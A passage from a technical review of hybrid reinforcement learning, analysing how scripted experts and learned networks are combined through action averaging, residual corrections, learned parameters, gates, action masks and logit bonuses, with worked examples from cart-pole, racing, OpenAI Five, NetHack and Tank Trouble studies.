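The correction is therefore the difference between the network's action and the expert's, scaled down by 1 − w. Averaging has a clear advantage over summing because setting w to 0 removes the expert. In a sum, the expert stays at full strength, and if it is a feedback controller, it may counteract the network's corrections as if they were disturbances. Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, give this as a reason to prefer averaging.

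The fullest theory of averaging comes from Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to fix a practical nuisance: the same algorithm on the same task can succeed with one random seed and fail with the next. Their algorithm, CORE-RL, runs the averaged policy, records what happens, updates the network with any standard policy-gradient method, and repeats. They write the weight in terms of a number λ:

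`w = λ / (1 + λ)`

λ = 0 means no expert, λ = 3 gives w = 0.75, and λ = 4 gives w = 0.8. The average is the action that minimises the squared distance to the network's proposal plus λ times the squared distance to the expert's, which is why the paper's title includes "regularization". Averaging worked better than using that penalty directly as a training loss or pretraining the network on the expert.

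### Does averaging reduce variance?

Each training update moves the network's weights by a learning rate times a noisy estimate of the gradient. Because of the noise, the network's action after the update differs from run to run, with some variance V. The expert's action is the same in every run and adds nothing to V, while the average multiplies the network's action by 1 − w. The variance of the executed action is therefore

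`(1 - w)² · V`

At w = 0.75 that is V/16.

The arithmetic is right, but it only compares single updates with the same gradient noise and learning rate. V is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so dividing the learning rate by four also gives V/16, without an expert. The advantage of averaging is that the other three quarters of the action come from a sensible expert. Averaging also reduces the exploration noise in the executed action to a quarter, which helps with tasks that need precision but slows the discovery of very different behavior.

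### Does averaging cause bias?

The price, according to Cheng and colleagues, is a permanent pull toward the expert. They measure this bias as the *total variation distance* D between the averaged policy and the best policy. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of actions. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never overlap. If D_sub is the distance between the expert and the best policy, their theorem states:

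`bias ≥ D_sub - (1 - w) · D(network, expert)`

`bias ≤ w · D_sub   (after training has converged)`

On this account, a heavy weight on a poor expert keeps the hybrid away from the best policy for good. But averaging alone can't have that effect. To make the average equal any desired action a\*, the network only has to output

`network(s) = (a* - w · expert(s)) / (1 - w)`

When the cart is at its target, the script commands 0 and the best command is −0.1. With w = 0.75, the network can output −0.4 to make the average −0.1. An unbounded network can cancel the script's contribution to the average in every state, just as an unbounded residual can cancel a script.

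The limit can come from the range of the network's output. If it must stay between −L and L, the hybrid can reach only

`w · expert(s) - (1 - w) · L   to   w · expert(s) + (1 - w) · L`

Forces in Cheng and colleagues' cart-pole task range from −10 to 10. At w = 0.8, a network limited to that range can therefore change the total force by at most 2 in either direction.

A limit can also come from what the training data record. Cramer and colleagues point out that CORE-RL trains on the averaged action as if the network had chosen it, and they built a small test to show the consequence. A cart balances a pole, the expert always pushes left, and expert and network each contribute half of their force. When the pole is upright and still, the best total force is zero. A network that trains on the total learns to output zero, half of the expert's push remains, and the pole falls. A network that trains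 on its own output learns to push right, and the pole stays up. In the failed case the error has a simple form:

`(1 - w) · a* + w · expert(s) - a* = w · (expert(s) - a*)`

The upper bound was meant to capture this proportionality, measured here as plain distance between actions. It holds when the network learns the best total action and ignores the mixing. Cheng and colleagues assume this in their proof, because they let the network converge as though the expert had no influence on it.

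Total variation is also the wrong measure for a deterministic expert. Such an expert puts all its probability on one exact action, while a network with Gaussian noise gives any single action a probability of zero, so the distance between them is 1 whether the expert is off by a millimetre or a metre. If the best policy is also Gaussian, D_sub is 1 and both bounds reduce to w. At w = 0.75, every deterministic expert, however good, would then cause a bias of exactly 0.75. Yet the compensating network above, with its noise scaled up by 1/(1 − w), reproduces the best policy with no bias.

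The mistake is in a step of the proof that averages the two probability distributions, whereas CORE-RL averages the actions themselves. Averaging the distributions gives a policy that follows the expert on a random share w of the steps and the network on the others, and the bounds are correct for that policy. The experiments don't test the bounds, because Cheng and colleagues report rewards but don't measure bias. Their reason is that deep reinforcement learning often fails to converge in practice.

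### A weight that follows the critic's errors

A fixed w treats a practised network like a new one. Cheng and colleagues therefore also let w change from state to state, using the critic's prediction error:

`δ = r + γ · Q(s′, a′) - Q(s, a)`

`λ = λ_max · (1 - exp(-C · |δ|))`

λ_max and C are tuning constants. If the critic predicted the previous step badly, λ rises and the expert gets more weight. The rule uses the previous step's error because the current error depends on a state that the system hasn't reached yet.

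The error can be small even when the critic is poor. In a task with sparse rewards, a critic that predicts zero everywhere makes no errors until the first reward arrives, so the formula would remove the expert when the network has learned least. Randomness in the environment causes the opposite problem by keeping δ large even after the critic has learned all it can.

Cramer and colleagues instead base the network's share of control on the disagreement among five critics trained on partly different data, measured as the standard deviation of their estimates. When it is below 0.03, the network has full control. Above 0.15, the network's share is 0.2, and in between the share changes linearly. Both the network and the critics also receive the current share as an input. Without it, the same network output would move the car by different amounts at different times, and the process would no longer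 be Markov given the network's inputs.

Cramer and colleagues tested this on a simulated racing car. The expert was a script that steers along the centre line and slows down for curves. With the network's share fixed at 0.5 or 0.7, the larger share gave faster driving but more crashes off the track. The adaptive weight reached about the same final performance as SAC alone, with far fewer failures in training. A version that updated its critics 20 times per step left the track fewer than 20 times on average during all of training. The researchers also gave CORE-RL's network the weight w as an input, and its returns rose while its failures fell. This is good evidence for giving the network w, though it comes from a single training track.

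### The stability guarantee

For tasks such as balancing a pole, Cheng and colleagues can also prove that the system stays near its balance point during training. The expert must be an *H-infinity controller*, a linear feedback law that an engineer designs to withstand the worst disturbance a linear model allows. The proof treats the network's disagreement with the expert as one more disturbance. It uses an energy-like function V(s) = sᵀPs and shows that V falls whenever the state is farther from the balance point than

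`R = (2/σ) · [ ‖P‖ · C_D + (1 - w) · ‖P·B‖ · C_π ]`

In this formula σ measures the robustness of the expert, B describes how actions enter the model, C_D bounds the model's error, and C_π bounds the difference between the network's action and the expert's. A larger w gives a smaller R. (Strictly, the argument confines the state to the smallest region of constant V that contains the ball of radius R, which can be somewhat larger than the ball.)

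The result depends on C_π, because if the network's output has no limit, neither does R, and averaging guarantees nothing. The product (1 − w) · C_π is the largest correction the network can make, so with one action coordinate, a bounded sum with b = (1 − w) · C_π has the same guarantee. The guarantee requires a limit on the correction, a controller of this type, and a model whose error can be bounded. Neither design gives such a guarantee for a list of rules with thresholds.

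### What CORE-RL achieved

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with DDPG as the learning algorithm, all with scripted experts.

| Task | Expert | Runs per setting | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | H-infinity controller from a model with about 60% error in mass and length | 6 | λ ≈ 4 (w ≈ 0.80) |
| Control the fourth of five cars, using 10-second pieces of recorded traffic from an 8-mile road | Rule that accelerates at 2.5 or brakes at −5 to keep its distance | 6 | λ ≈ 5 (w ≈ 0.83) |
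| Drive laps in the racing simulator TORCS, with 29 sensor readings | Simple feedback controllers for throttle, steering and brake | 5 | The adaptive weight |

In all three, the hybrid with a suitable weight beat both the expert and DDPG alone, and its results varied less between runs. Low weights on the expert gave poor and erratic results, and very high weights left too little room to improve. In the cart-pole task, the largest deviation from the balance point shrank as w grew, as the theory predicts. The best fixed weights gave the expert at least four fifths of the action.

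Two on-policy algorithms, PPO and TRPO, showed the same pattern on the first two tasks. Neither could finish a lap in TORCS by itself, and Cheng and colleagues report no hybrid results for them there. Five or six runs are also few for a claim about variance. Still, the experiments are decent evidence that a mediocre controller can stabilize an unstable algorithm, as DDPG is known to be.

### Letting the network set the script's own numbers

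The network can also leave the action alone and adjust the script's parameters p, such as gains, thresholds or target speeds:

`action = expert(s; p)   with   p = p₀ + c · tanh(f(s))`

The original parameter values are p₀, and c limits how far each one can move. The learning algorithm now treats the parameters as the action, so it still doesn't need the script's derivative.

The hybrid can produce only actions that the script's formula allows, so its performance depends on which parameters the network can set. In the cart example, the resting error is 0.1/k, where k is the gain. If the network can set only k, raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduces the error from 0.2 m to 0.1 m, but no gain can remove the error because the formula gives zero at the target for every k. If the network can also move the target, a shift of −0.2 m removes the error at the original gain of 0.5.

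*Learning hybrid locomotion skills* (Kasaei, Abreu and colleagues, 2023) compares this design with a bounded sum on the same script. A simulated humanoid 95 cm tall walks in place while its torso is pushed for 25 milliseconds at a time. The script plans footsteps from a simple pendulum model and uses feedback to correct the robot's balance. The network can change the step length, body height and feedback gains, and add up to 0.25 radians to each joint position. With the script alone, the robot withstood pushes of up to 380 newtons.

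| What the network controls | Gain in push resistance | Force withstood, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections to arm and leg joints | 34.2% | 510 N |
| Script parameters | 42.1% | 540 N |
| Both | 118.1% | 830 N |

The gain from using both is larger than the sum of the two separate gains. A plausible reason is that recovering from a hard push requires both a different step and quick limb movements, and each half of the network's output supplies one of these. Kasaei and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination, so the small difference between the first two rows may be chance. Their reward also penalises joint corrections but not parameter changes, which favours the second row.

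The other attraction is safety. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) has a network set a controller's parameters instead of correcting its torques, because there are fewer numbers to learn and the safe settings form a simple region with flat sides. In the work it extends, the network corrected torques directly, and a safety filter intervened up to 70% of the time on arms with many joints. The newer network receives a window of recent history, since the right settings may depend on information missing from a single state.

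Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *RMP²*, went further and made a whole hand-designed controller differentiable. An engineer splits a movement into subtasks, such as reaching a goal and avoiding obstacles. Each subtask has a desired acceleration and a matrix of weights, and the controller finds the joint acceleration that best fits all the desired accelerations under those weights. Training can follow gradients through this calculation, so learned subtasks or weights can be combined with hand-written collision avoidance. In simulated reaching tasks with two robot arms, this structure improved performance and safety. The method only works for hand-written policies that someone can rewrite as differentiable functions.

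### Correcting only where the base policy is uncertain

If a base policy is good in most states, corrections there can only do harm during early training. Dodeja and colleagues therefore put a gate in front of the residual:

`action = base(s)            if uncertainty(s) < τ`

`action = base(s) + f(s)     otherwise`

Dodeja and colleagues measure uncertainty by either distance from the training data or disagreement among trained copies. The threshold falls during training as τ = U · exp(−step / d), where U is its starting value and d controls how quickly it falls. By the end, the network is allowed to correct the base policy everywhere, so the gate limits exploration but not the final policy. When they kept τ constant, the hybrid could not improve much on its base policy.

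The method assumes that a confident policy is a correct one. On two versions of a simulated kitchen task, the base policies had learned from undirected play, so their actions were not necessarily useful even in familiar states. The hybrid did no better than its base policy when it used the distance measure, but disagreement among copies still worked.

Pinosky, Abraham and colleagues, in *Hybrid control for combining model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, replace the gate with a smooth rule. Their base is a learned policy with mean action μ and variance Σ, and the correction comes from a learned model of the environment:

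`action = μ(s) + Σ(s) · h(s)ᵀ · ρ(s)`

The term h(s)ᵀρ(s) is the direction in which the model predicts that changing the action would raise future reward. The variance Σ sets how far the action moves in that direction. A deterministic script has Σ = 0, so this formula would never correct it.

This is a general obstacle for scripts, which have no uncertainty of their own to measure. One could compare several copies of a script with slightly different gains, but they would probably share the same false assumption, just as every version of the cart's controller ignores the wind. Measuring how far the current state is from states in the script's successful episodes looks more promising, though none of these studies tried it. Cramer and colleagues avoid this obstacle by measuring the uncertainty of the critics that train alongside the network, and they tested their approach on a script.

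### What the network and the critic should know

Passing the script's action to the network as an extra input means the network doesn't have to learn every jump in the script's rules. A deterministic script computes its action from the state, so the network could in principle learn to do the same without the extra input.

If the base policy is stochastic, giving the network the base's command as an input also allows corrections that the state alone does not. Suppose that in one state the base commands +0.3 half the time and −0.1 the other half, and that the best action is 0. A network that receives only the state can subtract the average command, 0.1, but the executed actions are then +0.2 and −0.2. If the network also receives the command, it can cancel it exactly each time.

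When the base policy is stochastic, the critic must also account for the action it took, so Dodeja and colleagues' critic scores the combined action. Their replay buffer stores both the base action and the combined action, and each update of the network adds the base action to the network's output before passing the sum to the critic. In the cart-pole failure, the critic also scored the combined action, but the update skipped this last step and passed it only the network's output. *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* (2026) uses the same arrangement as Dodeja and colleagues, with a critic that scores the sum and a network that takes only the state as input.

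It is less settled whether the network should take the base action as input. *Elastra* and *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* both supply it. Yuan and colleagues tried both versions and usually got better results without it, though their critic did best when given the sum of the base action and the network's correction. Their Behavior Transformers are deterministic, so for those the base action added no information, and the small bounds on the correction left the network little room to use it. It seems reasonable to always give the critic the combined action, and to give the network the base action when the expert is random, has memory or changes its output abruptly at thresholds. With a smooth, deterministic script, a short trial of both versions takes little effort.

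The exception is when the reward penalizes the correction itself, as Kasaei and colleagues' does. If the expert's actions are also random, the same total action can earn different rewards depending on how much the expert and the network each contributed, so the critic needs both parts.

### Where an adapter can attach to a script

An adapter can change the activations inside a frozen network. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) attaches one to the hidden layers that generate a robot's movements. The adapter learned from recovery instructions and expert examples, without reinforcement learning. In a coffee-making task, the robot retried two filter-handling steps after a failure. With a lightweight adapter, it completed 94 of 100 trials on one step and 82 of 100 on the other, compared with 14 and 8 when the adapter was switched off.

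A script has no hidden layers, but an adapter can modify its intermediate results. In Silver and colleagues' pushing script, an adapter could shift the spot behind the block that the gripper aims for and leave the movement to the script. *Elastra* makes this kind of correction in a control system by changing the target positions of the joints, which an ordinary feedback controller then turns into torques. The other places to attach an adapter are the script's inputs, parameters and output. If the script is a compiled program that nobody can edit, an adapter can attach only to its inputs, its output and any parameters it exposes.

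The learned network can also take the expert's intermediate results as inputs. *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) gives the residual network the features from the base network's last hidden layer, so that it doesn't have to learn to interpret images again. In *Leveraging Engineering Expertise in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ackerman (2022) fed the network quantities that engineered controllers for legged robots compute, and both learning speed and final performance rose sharply. For an expert written as a list of rules, the equivalent inputs would be the number of the rule that fired and the distance to the nearest threshold.

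### Matching the design to the need

| Need | Design | What the expert must offer | Base policies tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close to an expert that is nearly right | Bounded sum | An action in every state | Mostly frozen networks, one scripted gait |
| Let the network take over where it has learned enough | Average, with w set by critic disagreement and shown to the network | An action in every state | Scripts |
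| Fix a good formula with wrong numbers | Learned parameters | Adjustable numbers | Scripts |
| Fix wrong numbers and a missing term | Learned parameters plus a bounded sum | Adjustable numbers and an action | One scripted gait |
| Explore only where the base is weak | Uncertainty gate | Training data or several trained copies | Frozen networks |
| Prove that the system stays near a balance point | Average or bounded sum with a hard limit on the correction | A robust linear controller and a bound on model error | Script (average only) |
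| Change an intermediate goal and keep the low-level control | Adapter on an intermediate result | Code or layers that someone can edit | Frozen networks, one scripted gait |

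## Joining them when actions are discrete choices

Motor commands are quantities, so a program can add 0.1 to one or average two of them. The game bot from the first section instead picks its move from a list: walk to the health pack, shoot, reload, or walk to the next waypoint. A program might number these moves 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the numbers are only labels. If the script picks "shoot" (1) and the network picks "reload" (2), the sum is 3, the label for walking to the next waypoint, and the average is 1.5, which isn't the label of any move.

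A designer therefore has to combine the script and the network before the final move is chosen, or divide control between them by type of decision or by state. To combine them, the designer can have the script remove moves from the network's list, raise the score of its own choice, or pass that choice to the network as an input.

### Dividing the decisions

In April 2019 a system called OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes attack each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a network trained with PPO controlled the heroes' movements, attacks and spells, while hand-written rules still made four kinds of decision:

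- which of a hero's four abilities to improve at each level, following a fixed schedule
- which items to buy, following a fixed order, plus a rule that kept up a stock of consumables such as healing items
- which six items to keep ready for use, roughly the most valuable ones
- where to send the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes

Berner and colleagues think the system could have become stronger without these rules, so its victory is not evidence that they helped. The team saw no reason to remove them once the system played at a superhuman level. Most were left over from the start of the project, when the network controlled only a few kinds of action. The team gradually gave it control of more, but each transfer took engineering work and could destabilise training, because the network might quickly learn never to use a new action before it had explored the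 few situations where the action helps.

The scripted purchases are part of the network's training environment, just as the expert is in the residual process, so the network needs the script's internal variables here too. OpenAI Five's inputs include the next item the script will buy. During training, the team also randomly deleted items from the buying order and inserted others to prepare the network for opponents who buy different items.

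Scripts can also use the network's outputs. One output predicted each hero's wealth rank within its team at the end of the game, and the buying rules used this to determine who should pay for shared items. Before a match, a hand-written search used the network's estimated chance of winning for each of the 4.9 million possible line-ups to pick the hero that did best against the opponent's strongest reply.

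OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. It played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items that let one player control several units, so its 2019 result against human champions holds only for that version.

### Letting the network choose which script runs

The network can also choose what to do and leave scripts to carry it out. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, tested this on NetHack, a text-based game in which the player descends through more than 50 dungeon levels, takes an amulet and returns to the surface. Death is permanent. They wrote 78 skills in Python, such as exploring a level, fighting at close range and picking up armour. A language model chooses a skill, and the script then issues game commands until it finishes or something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health.

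They trained two small language models with PPO, using three random seeds for each set of actions. The table gives the deepest dungeon level reached, on average, before and after 264 training updates.

| Actions available | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Single game commands | 1.08 → 1.46 | 1.17 → 1.54 |
| Scripted skills | 2.48 → 4.85 | 2.45 → 5.51 |
| Both | 1.48 → 4.80 | 1.81 → 4.97 |

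Agents with skills started out better and improved about seven times as much. Part of that larger improvement comes from how Cupiał and colleagues measured training. Every update used the same number of decisions, but one skill can cover many game steps, so agents with skills saw more of the game per update. They also improved faster per hour of training, which is the relevant comparison for computing costs.

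An agent that has only skills cannot do anything that the skills' author left out. In one game, a guard found the player in a vault and told the player to drop all gold, which no skill could do. GPT-5, which could use both skills and single commands, dropped the gold with single commands, walked out along the corridor and went back to using skills. When Cupiał and colleagues removed one family of skills at a time, an untrained language model with both kinds of action generally lost less performance than one with skills alone. Keeping the single commands is sensible wherever the skills are incomplete, though it more than doubled the running cost per game across 14 untrained models.

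### A gate between the script and the network

With a gate, the script and the network each produce complete moves, but in different states:

`move = network(s)   if gate(s) is open`

`move = script(s)    otherwise`

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition entry called RAPH that used this design. RAPH used a hand-written list of priorities to choose among skills for eating, exploring, managing the inventory and fighting. A network trained by reinforcement learning handled fighting, and the other skills were scripts. The network chose among 19 actions: walking or striking in one of eight directions, shooting in one of eight directions, and three scripted actions (waiting, praying and engraving a word that frightens weak monsters). Its inputs were hand-made features describing the map, the monsters and the hero's health.

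The gate changes the network's decision process, because many game steps can pass between two fights. RAPH's makers trained on the parts of each game with a hostile monster in view, joined end to end. If the network's next decision comes k steps after the current one, the Bellman equation becomes

`Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r₁ + γ · r₂ + ... + γ^(k-1) · r_k + γ^k · Q(s′, a′) ]`

With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps of scripted exploration between fights, the value of the next fight is multiplied by 0.99^50, or about 0.61. A program that treats the gap as a single step would multiply it by 0.99 and give too much weight to what happens after a long gap.

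A gate severely limits which policies the hybrid can learn, because wherever the script is in control, the hybrid can make only the script's move. For example, if a scripted explorer lets the hero starve, training the network to fight better will not prevent it.

Purely hand-written programs took the first three places in the competition. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, which won the prize for the best entry using a neural network. RAPH finished ahead of purely neural entries, including one from Kakao Brain that trained each of its policies for 10 billion steps. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) reported a gap of more than a factor of four between hand-written and neural entries. They trained networks on games played by AutoAscend and found that larger scale alone did not close the gap.

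The ranking compares whole entries, and RAPH and AutoAscend differed in their scripts as well as their designs. None of these studies put RAPH's fighting network into AutoAscend, which would have tested the gate directly. AutoAscend's fighting script scored 34 possible moves with a formula and took the best, and its makers named a trained network as a promising replacement for the formula. Ranking by median score also affected how the entries played. It rewarded teams for protecting weak characters, and some entries, including RAPH, ended games early or stayed near the top of the dungeon.

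The report on the competition concluded that no entry had come close to finishing the game, but a language model has since won it. In *PRO-LONG* (July 2026), Fox, Wang and colleagues gave language-model agents a searchable log of everything that had happened. The agents' best single game scored 25.7%, an estimate of the chance that a human player who had got that far would go on to win. On September 21, GPT-6 Astra won a full game on its third attempt, as Kenny (2026) recounts in *An LLM Beat NetHack*. The model still used scripts for tedious tasks, but it had written them itself, along with the rest of its supporting code.

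That character was a Valkyrie, one of the easier roles. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) describe all earlier wins by programs as narrow. Their company's search software now finds a winning path within five minutes for nearly 80% of the game's random starting conditions. This differs from winning a single game, because a search can explore many continuations of the same game.

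### Removing moves from the list

A network that chooses among discrete moves gives each move a raw score, its logit z_a. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities:

`p(a) = exp(z_a) / [ sum of exp(z_b) over all moves b ]`

A mask sets the logit of a forbidden move to minus infinity, which makes the move's probability zero and leaves the relative probabilities of the other moves unchanged. OpenAI Five masked actions with hand-written filters that checked, for example, whether a spell was ready and whether a valid target was nearby. The system supported up to 30 main actions, and an average of 8.1 were available at each step in the games against the world champions.

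Masks can greatly speed up learning. In the earlier example of 20 choices among four moves, random play found the single rewarded sequence once in 1.1 trillion episodes. With a mask that always leaves two moves, one of them correct, random play finds it once in 2^20 episodes, or about a million. But if the mask removes the correct move at even one of the 20 choices, the network can never earn the reward. Masks are therefore best for moves that are illegal or have no effect, and moves that the script's author merely considers bad should stay available.

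The training code must also apply the mask when it computes an update. PPO divides a move's new probability by its probability during play, and limits how far this ratio can differ from 1. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.40, and the mask removes other moves with a combined probability of 0.30. The move's probability during play is then 0.40/0.70, or 0.57. If the update ignores the mask, the ratio is 0.40/0.57, or 0.70, before the network has changed.

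### Adding the expert's preference to the logits

A milder method adds a bonus β to the logit z of the expert's move. Because exp(z + β) equals exp(β) · exp(z), the bonus multiplies the odds of that move against any other by exp(β). If the network has no preference among four moves, the expert's move gets probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + 3), and each of the others gets 1 / (exp(β) + 3).

| Bonus | Factor exp(β) | Expert's move | Each other move |
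|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.043 |
| 6 | 403 | 0.993 | 0.0025 |

Raising the bonus from 3 to 6 nearly ends exploration. Suppose the script's plan is wrong and correcting it takes three particular moves in a row, none of which the script would make. The untrained hybrid makes these moves about once in 12,000 attempts with a bonus of 3, and about once in 67 million with a bonus of 6.

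In principle, the network can cancel any finite bonus by lowering its own logit for the expert's move by β, so every move remains reachable, as with an unlimited residual. But the network has to try the other moves before it can learn that they are better.

#### When a bonus changes the move

During training, the program usually draws its move at random from the probabilities. Afterwards, it often takes the move with the highest logit instead. Let k be the network's own favourite and e the expert's move. The bonus changes the choice from k to e if

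`z_e + β > z_k,   which means   β > z_k - z_e`

The right-hand side is the network's margin, which equals the logarithm of p(k)/p(e), where both probabilities are the network's before the bonus. A bonus of 3 therefore ranks the expert's move above the network's most likely move whenever the latter is less than 20 times as likely as the expert's. With a bonus of 6, the limit is 403 times.

Some experts score every move, as AutoAscend's fighting script does, while a plain list of rules names only one. If such an expert adds an amount δ_b to the logit of each move b, the network's favourite k remains the choice as long as

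`z_k - z_b > δ_b - δ_k   for every other move b`

This always holds if the network's lead over its second choice is larger than the difference between the largest and smallest δ.

A bonus can greatly change how often a move is sampled without changing the top choice. Suppose the game bot's network gives "shoot" a probability of 0.96, "reload" 0.03 and everything else 0.01, and the script adds 3 to the logit of "reload". This multiplies the odds of "reload" by about 20 and raises its probability to 0.38, but "shoot" is still the top choice because it was 32 times as likely before the bonus. The bot would often reload during training, when it samples its moves, but never in a test that always takes the top move.

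A fixed bonus also loses influence during training, because the network's margins grow as it becomes more confident, and the bonus overrules it less often. With averaged continuous actions, in contrast, the expert keeps its share w until somebody changes it. A designer can prevent the bonus from losing influence by limiting the network's logits to between −L and L. No margin can then exceed 2L, so the network can still overrule the expert if the bonus is smaller than 2L, but the expert's move always wins if the bonus is larger.

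### Input, bonus or training target: the Tank Trouble study

The expert's output can instead enter the network as an ordinary input. The network then learns when to use the advice, so the designer doesn't have to choose a bonus. *Using Action-Conditioned Lookahead in a Learned Game Policy* (Jiang, 2026) compared this with a logit bonus in Tank Trouble, a game in which two tanks fire ricocheting shells at each other in a maze.

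The advice comes from a short simulation and a hand-written formula. For each of nine possible movements, the simulator holds the controls fixed for 24 frames, just under a second, and computes a score:

`score = min(d / 8, 1)            if the tank survives`

`score = -1 + 0.5 · (n / 24)      if it dies after n frames`

Here d is the distance from the tank to the nearest shell, in maze cells. The scores rate movements only on dodging, not on whether they help to win, so they are much less than a scripted expert. Jiang added them to a network that had already trained for 405 million steps, then trained it for another 4.2 million, about 1% more.

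All versions continued from this checkpoint, with three random seeds each. One version received the scores as inputs. Another added α · score to the logit of each movement, where α is a learned number that starts at zero and is the same in every state. A third did both. The last version used the scores only during training, in an additional loss that pulled the network toward the safest movements.

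The opponents in this extra training were a rule-based program and a planner that simulates possible controls before it moves. Jiang also tested the results against two frozen networks that were not used in the training. The table gives the average percentage of games won.

| Use of the scores | Rule-based opponent | Planner | First held-out network | Second held-out network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
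| None | 66.3 | 51.3 | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| Input | 75.8 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| Logit bonus | 67.0 | 53.5 | 14.2 | 13.1 |
| Input and logit bonus | 77.1 | 60.9 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
| Training only | 61.3 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 9.2 |

Using the scores as inputs gained 9.5 percentage points against the rule-based opponent and 7.3 against the planner, and the gain appeared in all three seeds. The bonus alone gained 0.7 and 2.2 points. With three seeds, the 95% interval for the bonus against the rule-based opponent runs from about −3 to +5, so the bonus may have had no effect. Adding it to a network that already had the inputs gained another 1.2 and 2.3 points, which is also within the uncertainty. Training-only use lowered performance by 5.0 and 1.3 points. Jiang chose the strength of its additional loss term after a single short trial, so the drop may be due more to that setting than to the method.

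#### Switching the bonus off

To measure how much the bonus affected individual decisions, Jiang then ran 9,216 game states through the networks that had both the inputs and the bonus, once with the bonus and once without it. Removing the bonus changed the top move in only 4 to 6 of the states, depending on the seed. In 58% of the states all nine movements had the same score, so the bonus could not have changed which movement ranked first. Even among the other 3,900 or so, removing it changed the top move in fewer than 1 in 600.

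A second test gave a similar result. Jiang trained networks with the scores of the nine movements swapped around in the bonus but kept the inputs correct. These networks' average win rates differed from those of the correct version by 0.1 points against the rule-based opponent and 0.5 against the planner.

The condition for changing a move, which Jiang also derives, helps explain this. Because the scores lie between −1 and 1, the bonus can shift one movement relative to another by at most twice the size of α. After 400 million training steps, the network probably had larger margins than that in most states. Using a single α is another handicap, because one number cannot express how the choice between dodging and taking a shot depends on the situation. A network with the scores as inputs can learn this. Jiang mentions other possible causes, including that the inputs make the bonus redundant,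 but the experiments do not separate them.

These results come from one game, one starting checkpoint and a simulator that reproduces the game's physics exactly. The part of the network that estimates future reward also received the inputs, so some of the gain may come from better estimates rather than better-informed moves. The held-out opponents were later versions from the same project, so they are a mild test. Jiang did not measure how much the simulations slow down play.

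The findings on the bonus are the least likely to carry over to a scripted expert paired with an untrained network. The network's margins start close to zero, so even a small bonus will decide most of its moves. An input has too little influence at first, because the network has not yet learned to follow the advice, so the hybrid doesn't start at the expert's level. Using both would give the hybrid a good start and a way to learn when the script is wrong, but Jiang's experiment did not test this.

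### An adapter that changed too much

Adding to the logits can also have a very large effect. *TacticCraft* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) attached adapters to DI-Star, a network that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The base policy here is learned and frozen, and the adapters were trained on recorded games between strong players instead of by reinforcement learning. They were meant to let a user choose a style of play, such as an early attack or a fast expansion, not to make the system stronger.

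Each adapter converts nine numbers describing the desired style into amounts to add to the logits for one part of the action, such as its type, target or location. Ma and colleagues set the adapters to output zero at first, so the system started out playing exactly like DI-Star. They tested four strengths of penalty for departing from the original policy during training. At an early checkpoint, the resulting versions won between 81% and 89% of games against the game's built-in opponent. At a later one they won 27% to 36%, and at the last checkpoint the three remaining versions won 14% to 18%. Some of the percentages, such as 31.25% (5 out of 16), suggest that few games were played, but the decline is too large to be chance.

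Ma and colleagues attribute the decline to specialisation in particular styles, but the design of the adapters could also explain it. The adapters receive only the nine style numbers, not the game state, so for a given style they add the same amounts to the logits in every state. As these amounts grow during training, they exceed the base policy's margin in more and more states, including those where its move was right. The strongest penalty did not prevent this, as the version that used it fell from 89% to 34%. An adapter for a scripted game bot would have the same problem unless it also received the game state, which would let it change the script's choice in some situations and not others.

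## Training the network without losing the expert's performance

A hybrid policy can match its expert's performance before training starts and fall below it soon afterwards. Several precautions reduce this risk, in this order: starting the correction at zero, collecting experience with the expert alone, preparing the critic, limiting the corrections and introducing them gradually, and continuing to compare the hybrid with the expert. Most of the difficulty lies in the critic, and published advice on how to prepare it conflicts.

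### Starting the correction at zero

A network whose last layer starts at zero can still learn. The gradient for each last-layer weight is a hidden unit's activation times the critic's gradient with respect to the action, and the hidden units are active because the earlier layers start with random weights. The first update changes only the last layer, because its zero weights block the gradient to the earlier layers. Later updates also change the earlier layers. If every layer started at zero, the hidden units would keep outputting zero and the network could learn only a constant correction.

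Zeroing the last layer is enough to make the network's initial correction zero in DDPG, where the network outputs a single action. In SAC and PPO, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation from which the correction is sampled, so the correction is usually nonzero even when the mean is zero. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 before the tanh, the typical correction is 0.63 times the residual bound b. This is only 0.06 for b = 0.1, but for b = 1 it is 0.63, which would overwhelm the actions of most hand-written policies.

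In *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge*, Yoneda, Schaff and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train a network that corrects hand-designed controllers for a three-fingered robot moving a cube to a target. They found that training improved greatly when the network's corrections started with a zero mean and a small standard deviation. In simulation, where scores closer to zero are better, the network improved a force controller's average score from −532 to −123 when the target was 20 cm above the ground. On the hardest level, which also specifies the cube's orientation, the average worsened from −1,421 to −1,527. Each average covers only ten episodes.

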